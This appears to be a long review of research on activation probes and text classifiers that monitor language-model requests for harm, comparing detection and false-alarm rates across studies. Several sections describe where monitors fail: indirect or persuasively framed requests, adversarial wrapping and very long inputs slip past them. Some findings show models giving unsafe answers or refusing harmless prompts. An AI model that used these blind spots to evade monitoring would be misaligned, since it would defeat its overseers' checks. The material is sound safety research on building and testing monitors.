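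| Text the agent read | Familiar: usual data | Familiar: matched data | New: usual data | New: matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

In familiar applications, the remedy sharply reduced false alarms, and the probe still flagged nearly all plain-text attacks. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% before. Some of this success may be because most of the simulated applications reuse the same attacker account or email address in every attack.

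False alarms on harmless instructions, such as asking someone to bring a laptop to a workshop, fell from 81% to 33%, even though no probe had trained on such text. This is encouraging for risk probes because it suggests that training on harmless examples about malware might also slightly reduce false alarms on harmless text about poisons.

However, each kind of negative mostly corrected its own kind of false alarm. When Kale and Vishwanath added only the twins, false alarms on twins fell from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes. When they added only the look-alikes, false alarms on look-alikes fell from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of twins. A developer would therefore need to know which shortcuts a probe is using, or collect negatives varied enough to cover the likely ones.

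The false-alarm rates make the results in new applications look stronger than they are. The median AUROC for separating attacks from their clean twins rose only from 0.91 to 0.92. The probe's scores were lower overall in these applications, which reduced false alarms but also made the probe miss more attacks, with detection falling from 89% to 58%. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, the new training data clearly improved on the standard probe for two of the six models. A monitor trained this way would need a new threshold, and possibly new examples, for each product.

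The same data also improved a text-only filter, so the benefit doesn't depend on activations. A developer could use the same examples to improve a classifier that needs less compute or is more convenient.

### Harmless chemistry and the pooling of tokens

Matched negatives may not be enough if a few words can determine a probe's score. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies streaming probes, which update their score as the model writes its reply. Earlier streaming probes were trained on plenty of harmless biology and chemistry but still raised false alarms on it. The paper attributes these false alarms partly to how training combines the scores of different tokens.

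These probes average the scores of the last 16 tokens at every point in the conversation. Earlier training methods gave most of the weight to the highest-scoring 16-token windows, so one passage full of technical terms could decide the outcome. He et al. instead average the eight highest-scoring windows and, on harmless examples, penalise scores that vary sharply between windows. But the windows overlap, and a single token appears in up to 16 of them, so all eight could contain the same alarming word and provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

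To train the chemistry probes, He and colleagues generated questions by combining rules about chemical weapons with different personas and situations. For each combination, they wrote a harmful question requesting prohibited information and a harmless, legitimate scientific question on a related topic. The pairs are only nearly matched, because their topics had to be related but not identical.

The new pooling improved results with the same training data, which supports their diagnosis. In the biology tests, it caught 35.6% more harmful conversations than strong earlier probes at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the chemistry tests, the score depended heavily on which harmless examples were used. He and colleagues measured this with a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. On Llama 3.1 8B, their probe scored 99.9% when the harmless examples were school and college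 exam questions, but only 68.0% when they were real users' chemistry questions. The best earlier probe scored 65.8% on those user questions. The overall chemistry AUROC of 98.7% almost completely hides this weakness.

Unlike the training data, the test data were not matched. The harmful examples came from attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the harmless ones came from exams, chemistry datasets and ordinary chats, so the probe could have used differences in style to tell them apart. He et al. also acknowledge that performance still gets worse in long professional conversations with many technical terms. Pooling can reduce the effect of an isolated term, but it can't help much when nearly every sentence contains one.

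### A test that word cues cannot pass

Word counts did well on Schwarz's matched pairs because each half contained some words that predicted its label. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed such cues in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, a study of detectors that check whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data.

A mean-difference probe reached an AUROC of 0.952 on an existing benchmark. Deleting the rule from the text and refitting the probe gave 0.955, as did substituting a rule from a different area of regulation. The probe was evidently detecting whether a case sounded like a violation, regardless of the rule. A classifier that counted words reached 0.896.

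Their new benchmark combines two rules with two cases, so that neither predicts the answer alone. A simplified example shows the idea:

| Rule | Company deletes records after 60 days | Company deletes records after 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete within 90 days | Complies | Violates |
| Keep for at least 90 days | Violates | Complies |

Each rule and each case appears in one violation and one compliant combination. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of one part for the rule and one for the case. A linear probe then gives each combination a score of r + s, where r depends only on the rule and s only on the case. For any values of r and s, the two violations have the same total score as the two compliant combinations. Barring ties, the violation therefore scores higher in exactly two of the four possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.5. A linear probe can do better only if the model has combined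 the rule and the case into a new feature.

Sadhu and colleagues built 200 such sets of four. Word counts scored exactly 0.500, and mean-difference probes fitted on other data scored 0.50–0.54. The best probe trained on the new benchmark, a small neural network on activations from Qwen3 8B, reached 0.670. Specialised guard models did no better than chance or barely better, including one that takes a written policy as input. That model cited the right clause in 91–95% of cases, but when the researchers replaced the clause with one that permitted the conduct, its verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases.

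A language model acting as a judge scored 0.507 when it had to answer in a single token and 0.849 when it could reason step by step first. The higher score shows that the benchmark is solvable, although the researchers tested the reasoning version on only 40 of the 200 sets. The task may be unusually hard for a probe, since every label depends on comparing numbers and the mean-difference probes read only the final token.

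Deciding whether to help a security analyst can also require combining the user's role, the operator's rules and the request. An operator might state in the prompt that the user is an authorised analyst and that authorised analysts may study malware but not deploy it. A probe that only added up separate scores for these three things could get the answer wrong. Matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests don't test for this error if the difference between them is written into the requests themselves.

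### Requests with no clear label

Schwarz labelled every request in the final pairs as either harmful or legitimate, but many real requests are neither. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts that change the stated intent but keep the task the same. Each set has a benign prompt, a malicious prompt, a dual-use prompt that could serve either purpose, and four paraphrases of the dual-use prompt. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 screened them. Four human annotators then checked the sets and agreed that each one kept to a single topic. Schwarz's pairs received less human review.

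The benchmark tests models' answers rather than probes. Uppaal and colleagues gave it to 20 models and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the replies. Models with similar average safety often differed in how often they were safe on all three versions of a task, much as probes with similar scores on broad data can differ on matched pairs. Averaged across models, 53% of the dual-use prompts got a safe answer to every wording, 21% got an unsafe answer to every wording, and 25% got safe answers to some wordings and unsafe answers to others. The true results may be worse, because the grader underestimated the harm in dual-use replies by about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 3 when checked against human ratings.

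Uppaal and colleagues also examined why models gave unsafe answers. They showed each model the same prompt again and asked whether it called for a full answer, a limited answer or a refusal. Sometimes the model chose a full answer, so it had apparently missed the risk. Other times it chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had given an unsafe reply. Both failures were common, and GPT-5.4's were more often of the second kind.

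A probe could be most useful in the second case, if the hidden states mark the request as risky while the model writes its unsafe reply. The benchmark doesn't test this, but its matched versions would suit such an experiment. The dual-use prompts would need a third label, which a monitor could use to send the request for closer review or ask for a limited answer.

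## Tests of whether monitors read harm, wording or the plan to refuse

A probe can score a benign request as harmful because its subject is dangerous. Harmful requests also tend to contain trigger words such as "bomb", come from datasets with a recognisable style, and lead the model to prepare a refusal. Matched pairs of harmful and benign requests hold the subject fixed, but a probe could still separate them by wording, dataset style or the model's preparation to refuse. Researchers have tested for these other cues by rewording prompts, leaving out whole datasets, and comparing models that refuse different requests.

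### Trigger words and sentence patterns

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state of each prompt's last token. For Llama 3.1 70B, they trained one probe on everyday instructions from Alpaca and harmful questions from ForbiddenQuestions. It classified 99.4% of held-out prompts from these sets correctly but detected only 0.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 0.5% of those in HarmBench. A probe trained on a different set of harmful prompts detected 16.7% and 13.0%, respectively.

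Sentence form may explain much of this collapse. Like Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mainly of instructions, so a probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as safe would miss nearly all their requests. The figures also depend on a fixed threshold. Schwarz's logistic probes missed many harmful requests too, although they ranked harmful requests above benign ones fairly well, so a detection rate near zero doesn't mean the scores were useless.

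In the more informative experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous part of each harmful prompt with something innocent but keep the sentence pattern, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models and four datasets, the probes still flagged 63–92% of these cleaned prompts as malicious. They had evidently relied on the sentence pattern, because the false-alarm rate dropped to between 0% and 17% when GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to remove it.

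These probes also relied on trigger words, flagging 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Schwarz's mean-difference probes flagged almost none of them, so sensitivity to alarming words varies widely with a probe's design, training data and threshold.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each prompt was safe. Three models answered correctly for 96.5–100% of the prompts in AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly, another set of everyday instructions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use that understanding. That may be right, but because these were the original prompts, a model that relied on trigger words could also have done well.

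### Harm probes on an almost untrained model

A probe that reads harm should fail on a model at the very start of training, because the model can't have learned what harm is. The researchers who compared harm categories in Olmo 3 7B tested probes on 39 checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training. On ordinary held-out prompts, the probes reached an AUROC of about 0.9 or more even near the start.

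Random weights can produce such scores because they still give different words different vectors, so a probe can pick out words that are common in harmful prompts and rare in Alpaca. When a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, the early AUROC fell to roughly 0.6–0.8 for some categories. It stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy, where some other cue must have remained after the rewriting.

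The researchers then compared harmful prompts with Wang and colleagues' cleaned versions, which have the same sentence structure. The probes now started near chance and mostly improved as the model trained. This supports a less pessimistic conclusion than Wang and colleagues drew, since the trained model seems to represent something that distinguishes making a bomb from making bread. With the paraphrased versions, which have a different structure from the harmful prompts, the probes again scored high at early checkpoints. An early checkpoint is therefore a useful baseline, because a probe's score on it can't come from a learned concept of harm.

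### Leaving out whole datasets

Developers often combine many datasets and hold back some prompts from each for testing. A probe can then do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin measured how much this inflates results for malicious-prompt classifiers. A logistic probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 on the held-back prompts and 0.912 on datasets left out of its training. The gap was between 8 and 16.5 points in all four models tested, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters.

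Performance on a new dataset was also hard to predict. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes caught 98.9% of one set of attacks on AI agents and 42.8% of HarmBench. On Qwen3.5 2B, they caught none of the same agent attacks.

Each dataset's style is easy to detect in the activations. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset from its hidden state was right 89.1% of the time. Eleven of the 17 datasets in the main test contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so knowing the dataset often reveals whether a prompt is malicious. But this doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

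Fomin describes dataset identity as entangled with safety. The 16 directions that best predict the dataset contained 9.2% of the safety probe's squared length, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Removing them worsened detection on left-out datasets by 1.75 points on average, though detection improved by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. Removing random directions made almost no difference. Most of these datasets have only one label, so directions that distinguish them will also tend to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The overlap could therefore come from the collection of datasets rather than the model's geometry, and Fomin doesn't treat it as proof of entanglement inside the model.

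Activations can still help when the style is new. Sadhu and colleagues fitted a mean-difference probe and a TF-IDF classifier on ten sources of text and tested both on an eleventh, repeating this for each source. Both averaged an AUROC of 0.728, but their scores differed widely on some sources. On compliance cases from which the researchers had removed the stated outcome, the probe scored 0.783 and TF-IDF 0.523. On questions about law, the probe scored 0.549 and TF-IDF 0.865.

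### Latent Guard

A monitor may detect the model's plan to refuse instead of harm. This is harder to rule out than reliance on wording or style, because the plan arises from the same request that the monitor classifies. To avoid this problem, Zhao and colleagues designed their monitor, Latent Guard, to use the hidden state at the last token of the user's instruction, which reflected harm more than refusal in their tests.

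Latent Guard compares that hidden state with two averages at every layer, one for harmful requests and one for harmless ones:

score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)]

Latent Guard flags a request if the score is zero or higher, meaning that the request is at least as close to the harmful average as to the harmless one. A model may internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it, so the monitor could flag harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues report that on Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of harmful requests with persuasive framing, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

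Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, retested the method on 15 open chat models with up to 32 billion parameters. They compared 38 "readers", or ways of turning hidden states into a harm score, including versions of Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and refusal directions. Half used the last token of the instruction, and half used the last token of the chat template, just before the reply begins.

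### Judgment and plan

Mishra and colleagues treat a reader's score as a mixture:

score = a × judgment + b × plan + noise

A monitor's score can combine a judgment of harm, based on features such as the request's topic, the act it asks for and the context, with the model's own tendency to refuse. Models mostly refuse harmful requests, so a score dominated by either part will look good on ordinary tests. But a score dominated by the tendency to refuse is a poor check on the model, because it falls when persuasive wording makes the model willing to answer a harmful request and rises when the model is about to refuse a harmless one.

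The researchers can't measure a and b directly, so they look at requests on which two models disagree. Suppose models A and B disagree on four prompts, and a monitor built on either model gives the same scores:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Score from both monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Answers | 9 |
| 2 | Refuses | Answers | 6 |
| 3 | Answers | Refuses | 7 |
| 4 | Answers | Refuses | 4 |

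There are four ways to pair a prompt that A refused with one it answered. The refused prompt scores higher in three of them, so the score predicts A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.75. The labels are reversed for B, so its AUROC is 0.25. Adding the two AUROCs and subtracting 1 gives zero. The result is zero whatever the scores are, as long as the two monitors agree, because anything that improves the prediction of A's refusals on these prompts worsens the prediction of B's by the same amount.

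Suppose B's monitor instead scores prompts 3 and 4 at 9 and 6, and prompts 1 and 2 at 7 and 4. Each monitor predicts its own model's refusals with an AUROC of 0.75, so the result is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. A positive result means the scores follow each model's own decisions. For comparison, Mishra and colleagues used the probability that a model's reply begins with a typical refusal word, which scored 0.45–0.49 on this test.

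Latent Guard's median result across pairs of models was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply on 1,048 ordinary prompts, and 0.05 and 0.42 on reworded prompts. This supports the difference Zhao and colleagues reported between the two positions and extends it to many more models. The plan to refuse also develops with depth. At the token before the reply, the first 40% of layers were about as independent of the refusal as the end of the instruction was, and the dependence grew in later layers.

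The test can't detect any part of the plan to refuse that all the models share, because that part would cancel out just as a judgment does. An independent monitor must therefore have a low result, but a low result doesn't prove that a monitor is independent.

### The reading at the end of the instruction

To test how well the independent reading detects harm, Mishra and colleagues ran the activation monitors on 2,248 reworded prompts. The 1,712 harmful ones had altered surface wording, persuasive framing or adversarial wrapping. Of the 536 harmless ones, 300 had similar wrapping and 236 were everyday instructions with one or two violent- or criminal-sounding words. Ordinary held-out prompts would have been too easy a test, since every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on them.

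The researchers also used each model's refusals as a detector. The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For a fair comparison, they set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. These are the medians across the 15 models:

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, as published | End of the instruction | 0.62 | 23% |
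| Linear probe | End of the instruction | 0.81 | 32% |
| TF-IDF classifier | Text only | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | Text only | 0.79 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text only | 0.81 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, moved | Just before the reply | 0.78 | 44% |
| The model's own refusals | – | – | 32% |

The published Latent Guard ranked harm less accurately than a TF-IDF classifier, which uses word counts, in every model. The TF-IDF classifier learned from 2,000 examples of each class and Latent Guard from 100, but giving Latent Guard the larger set only raised its AUROC to 0.65. The linear probe, trained on the same 2,000 examples per class, beat the TF-IDF classifier but roughly tied with a logistic regression on sentence embeddings. For most purposes, then, the activations at this position offered little that a small text classifier couldn't learn.

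Prompts with persuasive framing were an exception. On these prompts, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the sentence-embedding classifier's, and the probe did better in all 15 models. It needed 2,000 examples per class to achieve this.

The prompts could still be classified from their text with some success. Jev, a hosted classifier from the company TypeSafe, had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 67% of the harmful prompts without access to the models' activations. However, each of its judgments requires a separate call to an outside service, and avoiding such calls is the main practical advantage of a probe.

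### The reading just before the reply

Moving Latent Guard to the last template token, with the same 200 training prompts, raised its median catch rate from 23% to 44%, compared with a median refusal rate of 32%. It caught more prompts than the model refused in 12 of the 15 models, and fewer in none. The median improvement over refusals was 7.4 percentage points, which differs from the 12-point gap between the medians because the improvement was calculated for each model before taking the median.

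Mishra and colleagues attribute the improvement to detecting the model's decision to refuse more accurately. Directions they built to detect refusal caught almost exactly as many harmful prompts. Training on more examples labelled by harm also made the probe worse. With 100 examples per class, a linear probe at this position beat the model's refusals by 8.2 points, but with 2,000 it fell 2.5 points short of them. If the probe's advantage had come from detecting harm, more harm labels should have helped.

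A monitor that reads the refusal decision can catch more than the refusals themselves, partly because the researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. When asked for statistics insulting blonde people, one model said that no credible evidence supported the claim, and this counted as an answer. In a separate check of 135 harmful prompts counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others gave partial or sanitised help, or refused in words that weren't on the list. A monitor that detects a strong inclination to refuse will flag many of these near-refusals.

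Some of the improvement could still be real, because the check sampled answered prompts in general, not specifically the ones the monitor had flagged. When the researchers looked at the openings of 12 flagged replies, three or four showed the model complying outright.

The same pattern held across all 38 readers. Every reader that clearly beat the refusals scored at least 0.25 on the disagreement test, and no reader scored between 0.18 and 0.25. Many of the readers share training data and methods, so they aren't 38 independent confirmations. Following the refusal decision wasn't enough to beat the refusals. The probability of a refusal word at the start of the reply followed the decision most closely of all, but it caught no more than the refusals did.

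A harmless prompt asking for synonyms for "happy" that the writer can "murder" in an essay shows how Latent Guard's results differ between the end of the instruction and the position just before the reply. Llama 3 8B answers the prompt, and Latent Guard raises a false alarm only at the end of the instruction, probably because of the word "murder". Gemma 3 12B mistakenly refuses the prompt, and Latent Guard raises a false alarm only at the position just before the reply, which matches the refusal.

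### Alarming but harmless wording

Mishra and colleagues compared the model's refusals with a linear probe at the end of the instruction, which was mostly independent of the refusal decision. They set the threshold using only the 236 harmless prompts with alarming words. The probe caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the refusals did. A neural network trained on sentence embeddings of the same examples caught only 3 points more than the refusals.

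The probe and the embedding classifier had both trained on similar harmless prompts, taken from collections designed to expose excessive refusal. Only the probe learned the distinction, so the activations seem to contain useful information here that the embeddings lack.

At that threshold, the probe also flagged 59% of the harmless prompts with adversarial wrapping, while the model refused only 4% of them. When the researchers set the threshold on the wrapped prompts instead, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught was 8 percentage points lower than the share the model refused. An operator whose users often write about "killing" processes but rarely use elaborate role-play or framing might accept the false alarms at the first threshold, but an operator with mixed traffic probably wouldn't.

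### The case for an independent signal

Latent Guard's accuracy is only part of Zhao and colleagues' argument for a separate harm signal. Besides the steering tests and jailbreak results described earlier, they report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its harm signal. A monitor whose signal survived such fine-tuning would be valuable even if it were no more accurate than a text classifier, because it would keep working after someone had tampered with the model's refusals. The retest didn't include this kind of tampering.

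Mishra and colleagues reproduced part of the effect. When they set the threshold on ordinary harmless prompts, the linear probe flagged 72% of the persuasively framed harmful prompts that models had answered, and 79% of the wrapped ones. So the harm signal often persists when the model fails to refuse. But at the same threshold, the probe also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts, compared with 4.5% for the refusals. A high detection rate on harmful prompts alone, such as the 75% on Qwen2, doesn't rule out false alarms like these.

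The threshold also helps explain why Llama Guard 3 looked so weak in the original comparison. Persuasive framing barely changes how it ranks requests but pushes most of their scores below its threshold. It flagged only 11% of the persuasively framed requests whose plain versions it flagged. With its threshold set to match the false-alarm rate of the models' refusals, it caught more harmful prompts in every model than Latent Guard applied at the end of the instruction.

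Zhao and colleagues inferred that refusal forms at the template tokens partly because models refused less when those tokens were missing. Mishra and colleagues weakened this evidence by repeating the test on 18 models and finding that the replies mostly became incoherent, not compliant. For Llama 3 8B, the number of harmful requests counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but the share of these in which the model actually complied fell from 88% to 10%.

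How long the harm signal lasts also depends on the rewording. *HARC* (2026) reports that some adversarial rewordings lower only the refusal signal, some the harm signal, and others both.

The retest does not rule out a better monitor, because it tried only simple readers at two token positions. All 38 readers could have missed a judgment spread over several tokens, or one that an attention-based probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, would find. Models larger than 32 billion parameters might also represent harm more clearly. Mishra and colleagues add that judging refusals from the full reply could change the results at the token just before the reply, for example if most of the flagged "answers" turned out to be full compliance. At the end of the instruction, better labels would probably only strengthen their conclusion, because they would count more replies as refusals.

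### Monitors and refusals miss the same requests

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026), published shortly before the retest, did include an attention-based probe. Karne argues that a monitor matters most on harmful requests that the model would answer, since catching one it would refuse anyway adds little. The study used 647 harmful requests, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt wording with the same intent. Gemma 4 31B answered 340 of the indirect versions in at least one of eight attempts, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

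Karne set every monitor to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. On the indirect versions, they did as follows:

| Monitor | Type | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | Activations | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
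| Attention probe | Activations | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |

All seven monitors caught requests the model refused more often than requests it answered, including in the direct and blunt versions. The attention probe did no better than the simpler probe on answered requests, at least for this model and training set. Overall scores hide this problem, since the attention probe still had an AUROC of 0.92 on the indirect requests.

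Karne checked whether indirect requests are simply less harmful, which would make the model right to answer them. The check covered the 344 requests that the model refused when they were blunt but answered in a softer wording. For 297 of them, two independent graders both judged at least one answer harmful when they read it as a reply to the original request.

A high ratio doesn't show that a monitor reads the model's refusal, because Llama Guard 3 has the highest ratio and its only input is the text. Karne's explanation is that models and monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. The target model's own harm reading fits this explanation. It averaged 3.1 to 4.9 standard deviations above ordinary harmless prompts for refused requests and 1.2 to 1.5 for answered ones. Latent Guard's threshold was 2.1.

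Karne also tested the explanation by steering Qwen3Guard. Adding the average difference between blunt and indirect versions to its activations, without changing the text, raised the share of answered requests it flagged from 26% to 100%. Adding a random vector of the same size had no effect. A difference computed entirely from harmless requests still raised the share to 96%, so bluntness alone can change this guard's verdict. Mishra and colleagues think explicit wording accounts well for readings at the end of the instruction. For readings taken just before the reply, they attribute the shared misses to the refusal decision.

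Combining monitors helps little if they all miss indirect requests. Each combination raised an alarm whenever any of its monitors did. With total false alarms held at 1%, no pair beat the best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, which let through 153 of the 344 requests. All seven together let through 184, because each needed a stricter threshold to keep the total within 1%.

Retraining worked better. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on different mixtures and tested it on requests it had not seen:

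| Training data | Answered indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

When only the harmful examples used indirect wording, the guard learned to treat such wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings largely removed that shortcut. The guard remained too sensitive to alarming words, because the harmless examples rarely contained any.

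Karne added 1,350 hard negatives from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal. They lowered the false-alarm rate on XSTest only from 9.4% to 8.3%, while average detection on 24 other sets of harmful prompts fell from 55% to 44%, the same as before any fine-tuning. These hard negatives are mostly indirect requests close to a harmful subject, so the guard learned to discount indirect wording. XSTest false alarms fell to 4.8% when the training instead used new harmless requests containing alarming words, again in three wordings, and penalised changes to the guard's original scores on harmless text. The guard still caught 88% of the answered indirect requests, but it became worse at detecting persuasive framing.

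Karne retrained only text classifiers, so it isn't known whether the same data would repair an activation probe. There is some reason to expect it to help, because the linear probe that Mishra and colleagues trained on 2,000 varied examples per class no longer lost accuracy when harmful requests were framed persuasively.

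## Probes in deployed systems and the cost of false alarms

Harmful prompts often make up half of a test set but are probably much rarer in a public chatbot's traffic. Even a small false-alarm rate can therefore produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

### When nearly every request is harmless

As an illustration, suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. A million requests then contain 100 harmful ones, and the probe catches 95 of them. The other 999,900 requests produce 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. The share of alerts that are real is the precision:

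precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Half of the alerts would be real only if f fell to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm in roughly 10,500 harmless requests.

An average rate also doesn't show who gets the false alarms. In a second illustration, 2% of harmless requests are legitimate work on dangerous subjects. The probe flags 70% of these and 0.1% of all other harmless requests. A million harmless requests then produce 14,000 false alarms on the legitimate work and 980 on everything else. About 93% of the false alarms fall on 2% of the requests, although the overall false-alarm rate is 1.5%. The 70% is invented, but Schwarz's mean-difference probes did about as badly or worse on the main set of matched pairs.

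An alert is much weaker evidence of harm when it concerns a specialist's request. If the probe catches 95% of harmful requests on every subject, but also flags 70% of benign requests on a dangerous subject and 0.1% on other subjects, an alert multiplies the odds of harm by about 1.4 on the dangerous subject and by 950 on the others.

### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose this subject partly because harmful requests closely resemble common defensive ones. Their tests therefore use separate sets for different kinds of harmless request. One set contains ordinary coding requests, and another contains hard negatives that security experts selected, such as questions about how a past breach happened and requests to review code for vulnerabilities. A third contains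 synthetic conversations that develop like an attack but never become malicious.

The researchers set each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates:

error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight w is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives (harmless security questions). One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as 10 points of missed attacks or 25 points of false alarms on hard negatives. These weights make sense for a general product, but they give little weight to false alarms on a security analyst's questions. According to the paper's list of datasets, the data for choosing thresholds contained no hard negatives, so their weight mattered only in the final comparison.

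Long inputs caused a separate problem. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and the long test prompts built from ordinary traffic averaged more than 900,000. If a probe averages its scores over that many tokens, a 100-token attack contributes only about 1/9,000 of the result. An attention probe can give some tokens more weight, but it still divides the weight among all of them. Using only the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution, but any harmless token can then set off a false alarm. One probe of this kind flagged 44% of the long ordinary prompts.

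The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. A small neural network first transforms each token's activation. The probe then computes a weighted average of the token scores in every window of ten tokens, and uses the highest average:

score = max over t of ( Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ )

The sums cover the ten tokens ending at position t, and v is a token's score and α its learned attention weight. (The actual probe has ten such attention heads.) A harmful passage then keeps its full effect no matter how long the rest of the prompt is.

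These are the results for the selected probe, two older designs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt asking it to classify the request:

| Test set | Linear probe, averaged | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests flagged, short | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary requests flagged, long | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
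| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automatically disguised attacks missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

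The new design largely solved the problem with long inputs, although its training data contained only short ones. Training an ordinary attention probe on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

Every classifier still raised false alarms on harmless security questions. The selected probe flagged them about ten times as often as ordinary short requests. Flash flagged them even more often, so the error isn't specific to probes. The exact rates are uncertain because, judging by the percentages, the two security sets contained only about 149 questions and 61 conversations.

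Flash has the lower overall error in the table, where missed attacks have a weight of 5. With a weight of 1 and thresholds chosen to match, the selected probe had the lower error, at 0.9% compared with 1.3% for Flash. The paper's headline claim that its probes outperform language models therefore holds with a weight of 1 but not with a weight of 5.

In the combined system mentioned earlier, the probe clears requests that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one, and Flash decides the rest. This appeared to give lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more requests to Flash made the results worse, so the probe must have been correcting some of Flash's mistakes. Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini products, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for that deployment.

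### Probes that escalate instead of blocking

If a probe only decides which requests need a closer look, a false alarm costs some computation instead of a refusal. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested this design at Anthropic on requests for information about biological weapons. The cost for harmless traffic is

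cost = c₁ + f·c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless requests that the first stage passes on. Suppose the probe costs 0.1% as much as running the main model, and the second classifier costs as much as the main model itself. If the probe passes on 5% of harmless requests, monitoring adds 5.1% to the cost instead of 100%. (The 0.1% is Anthropic's illustrative figure, because the real one is confidential.)

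Of their probes that performed well, the one that needed the least compute kept a running average of its token scores, giving half the weight to the newest token, and used the highest value that average reached. On its own, it performed about as well as separate classifiers that used 2–9% as much compute as the main model. As a first stage, it cut the compute needed for monitoring more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Some two-stage systems even did slightly better than the larger classifier alone, because the first stage cleared harmless requests that the second would have flagged. However, any harmful request that the first stage clears never reaches the second.

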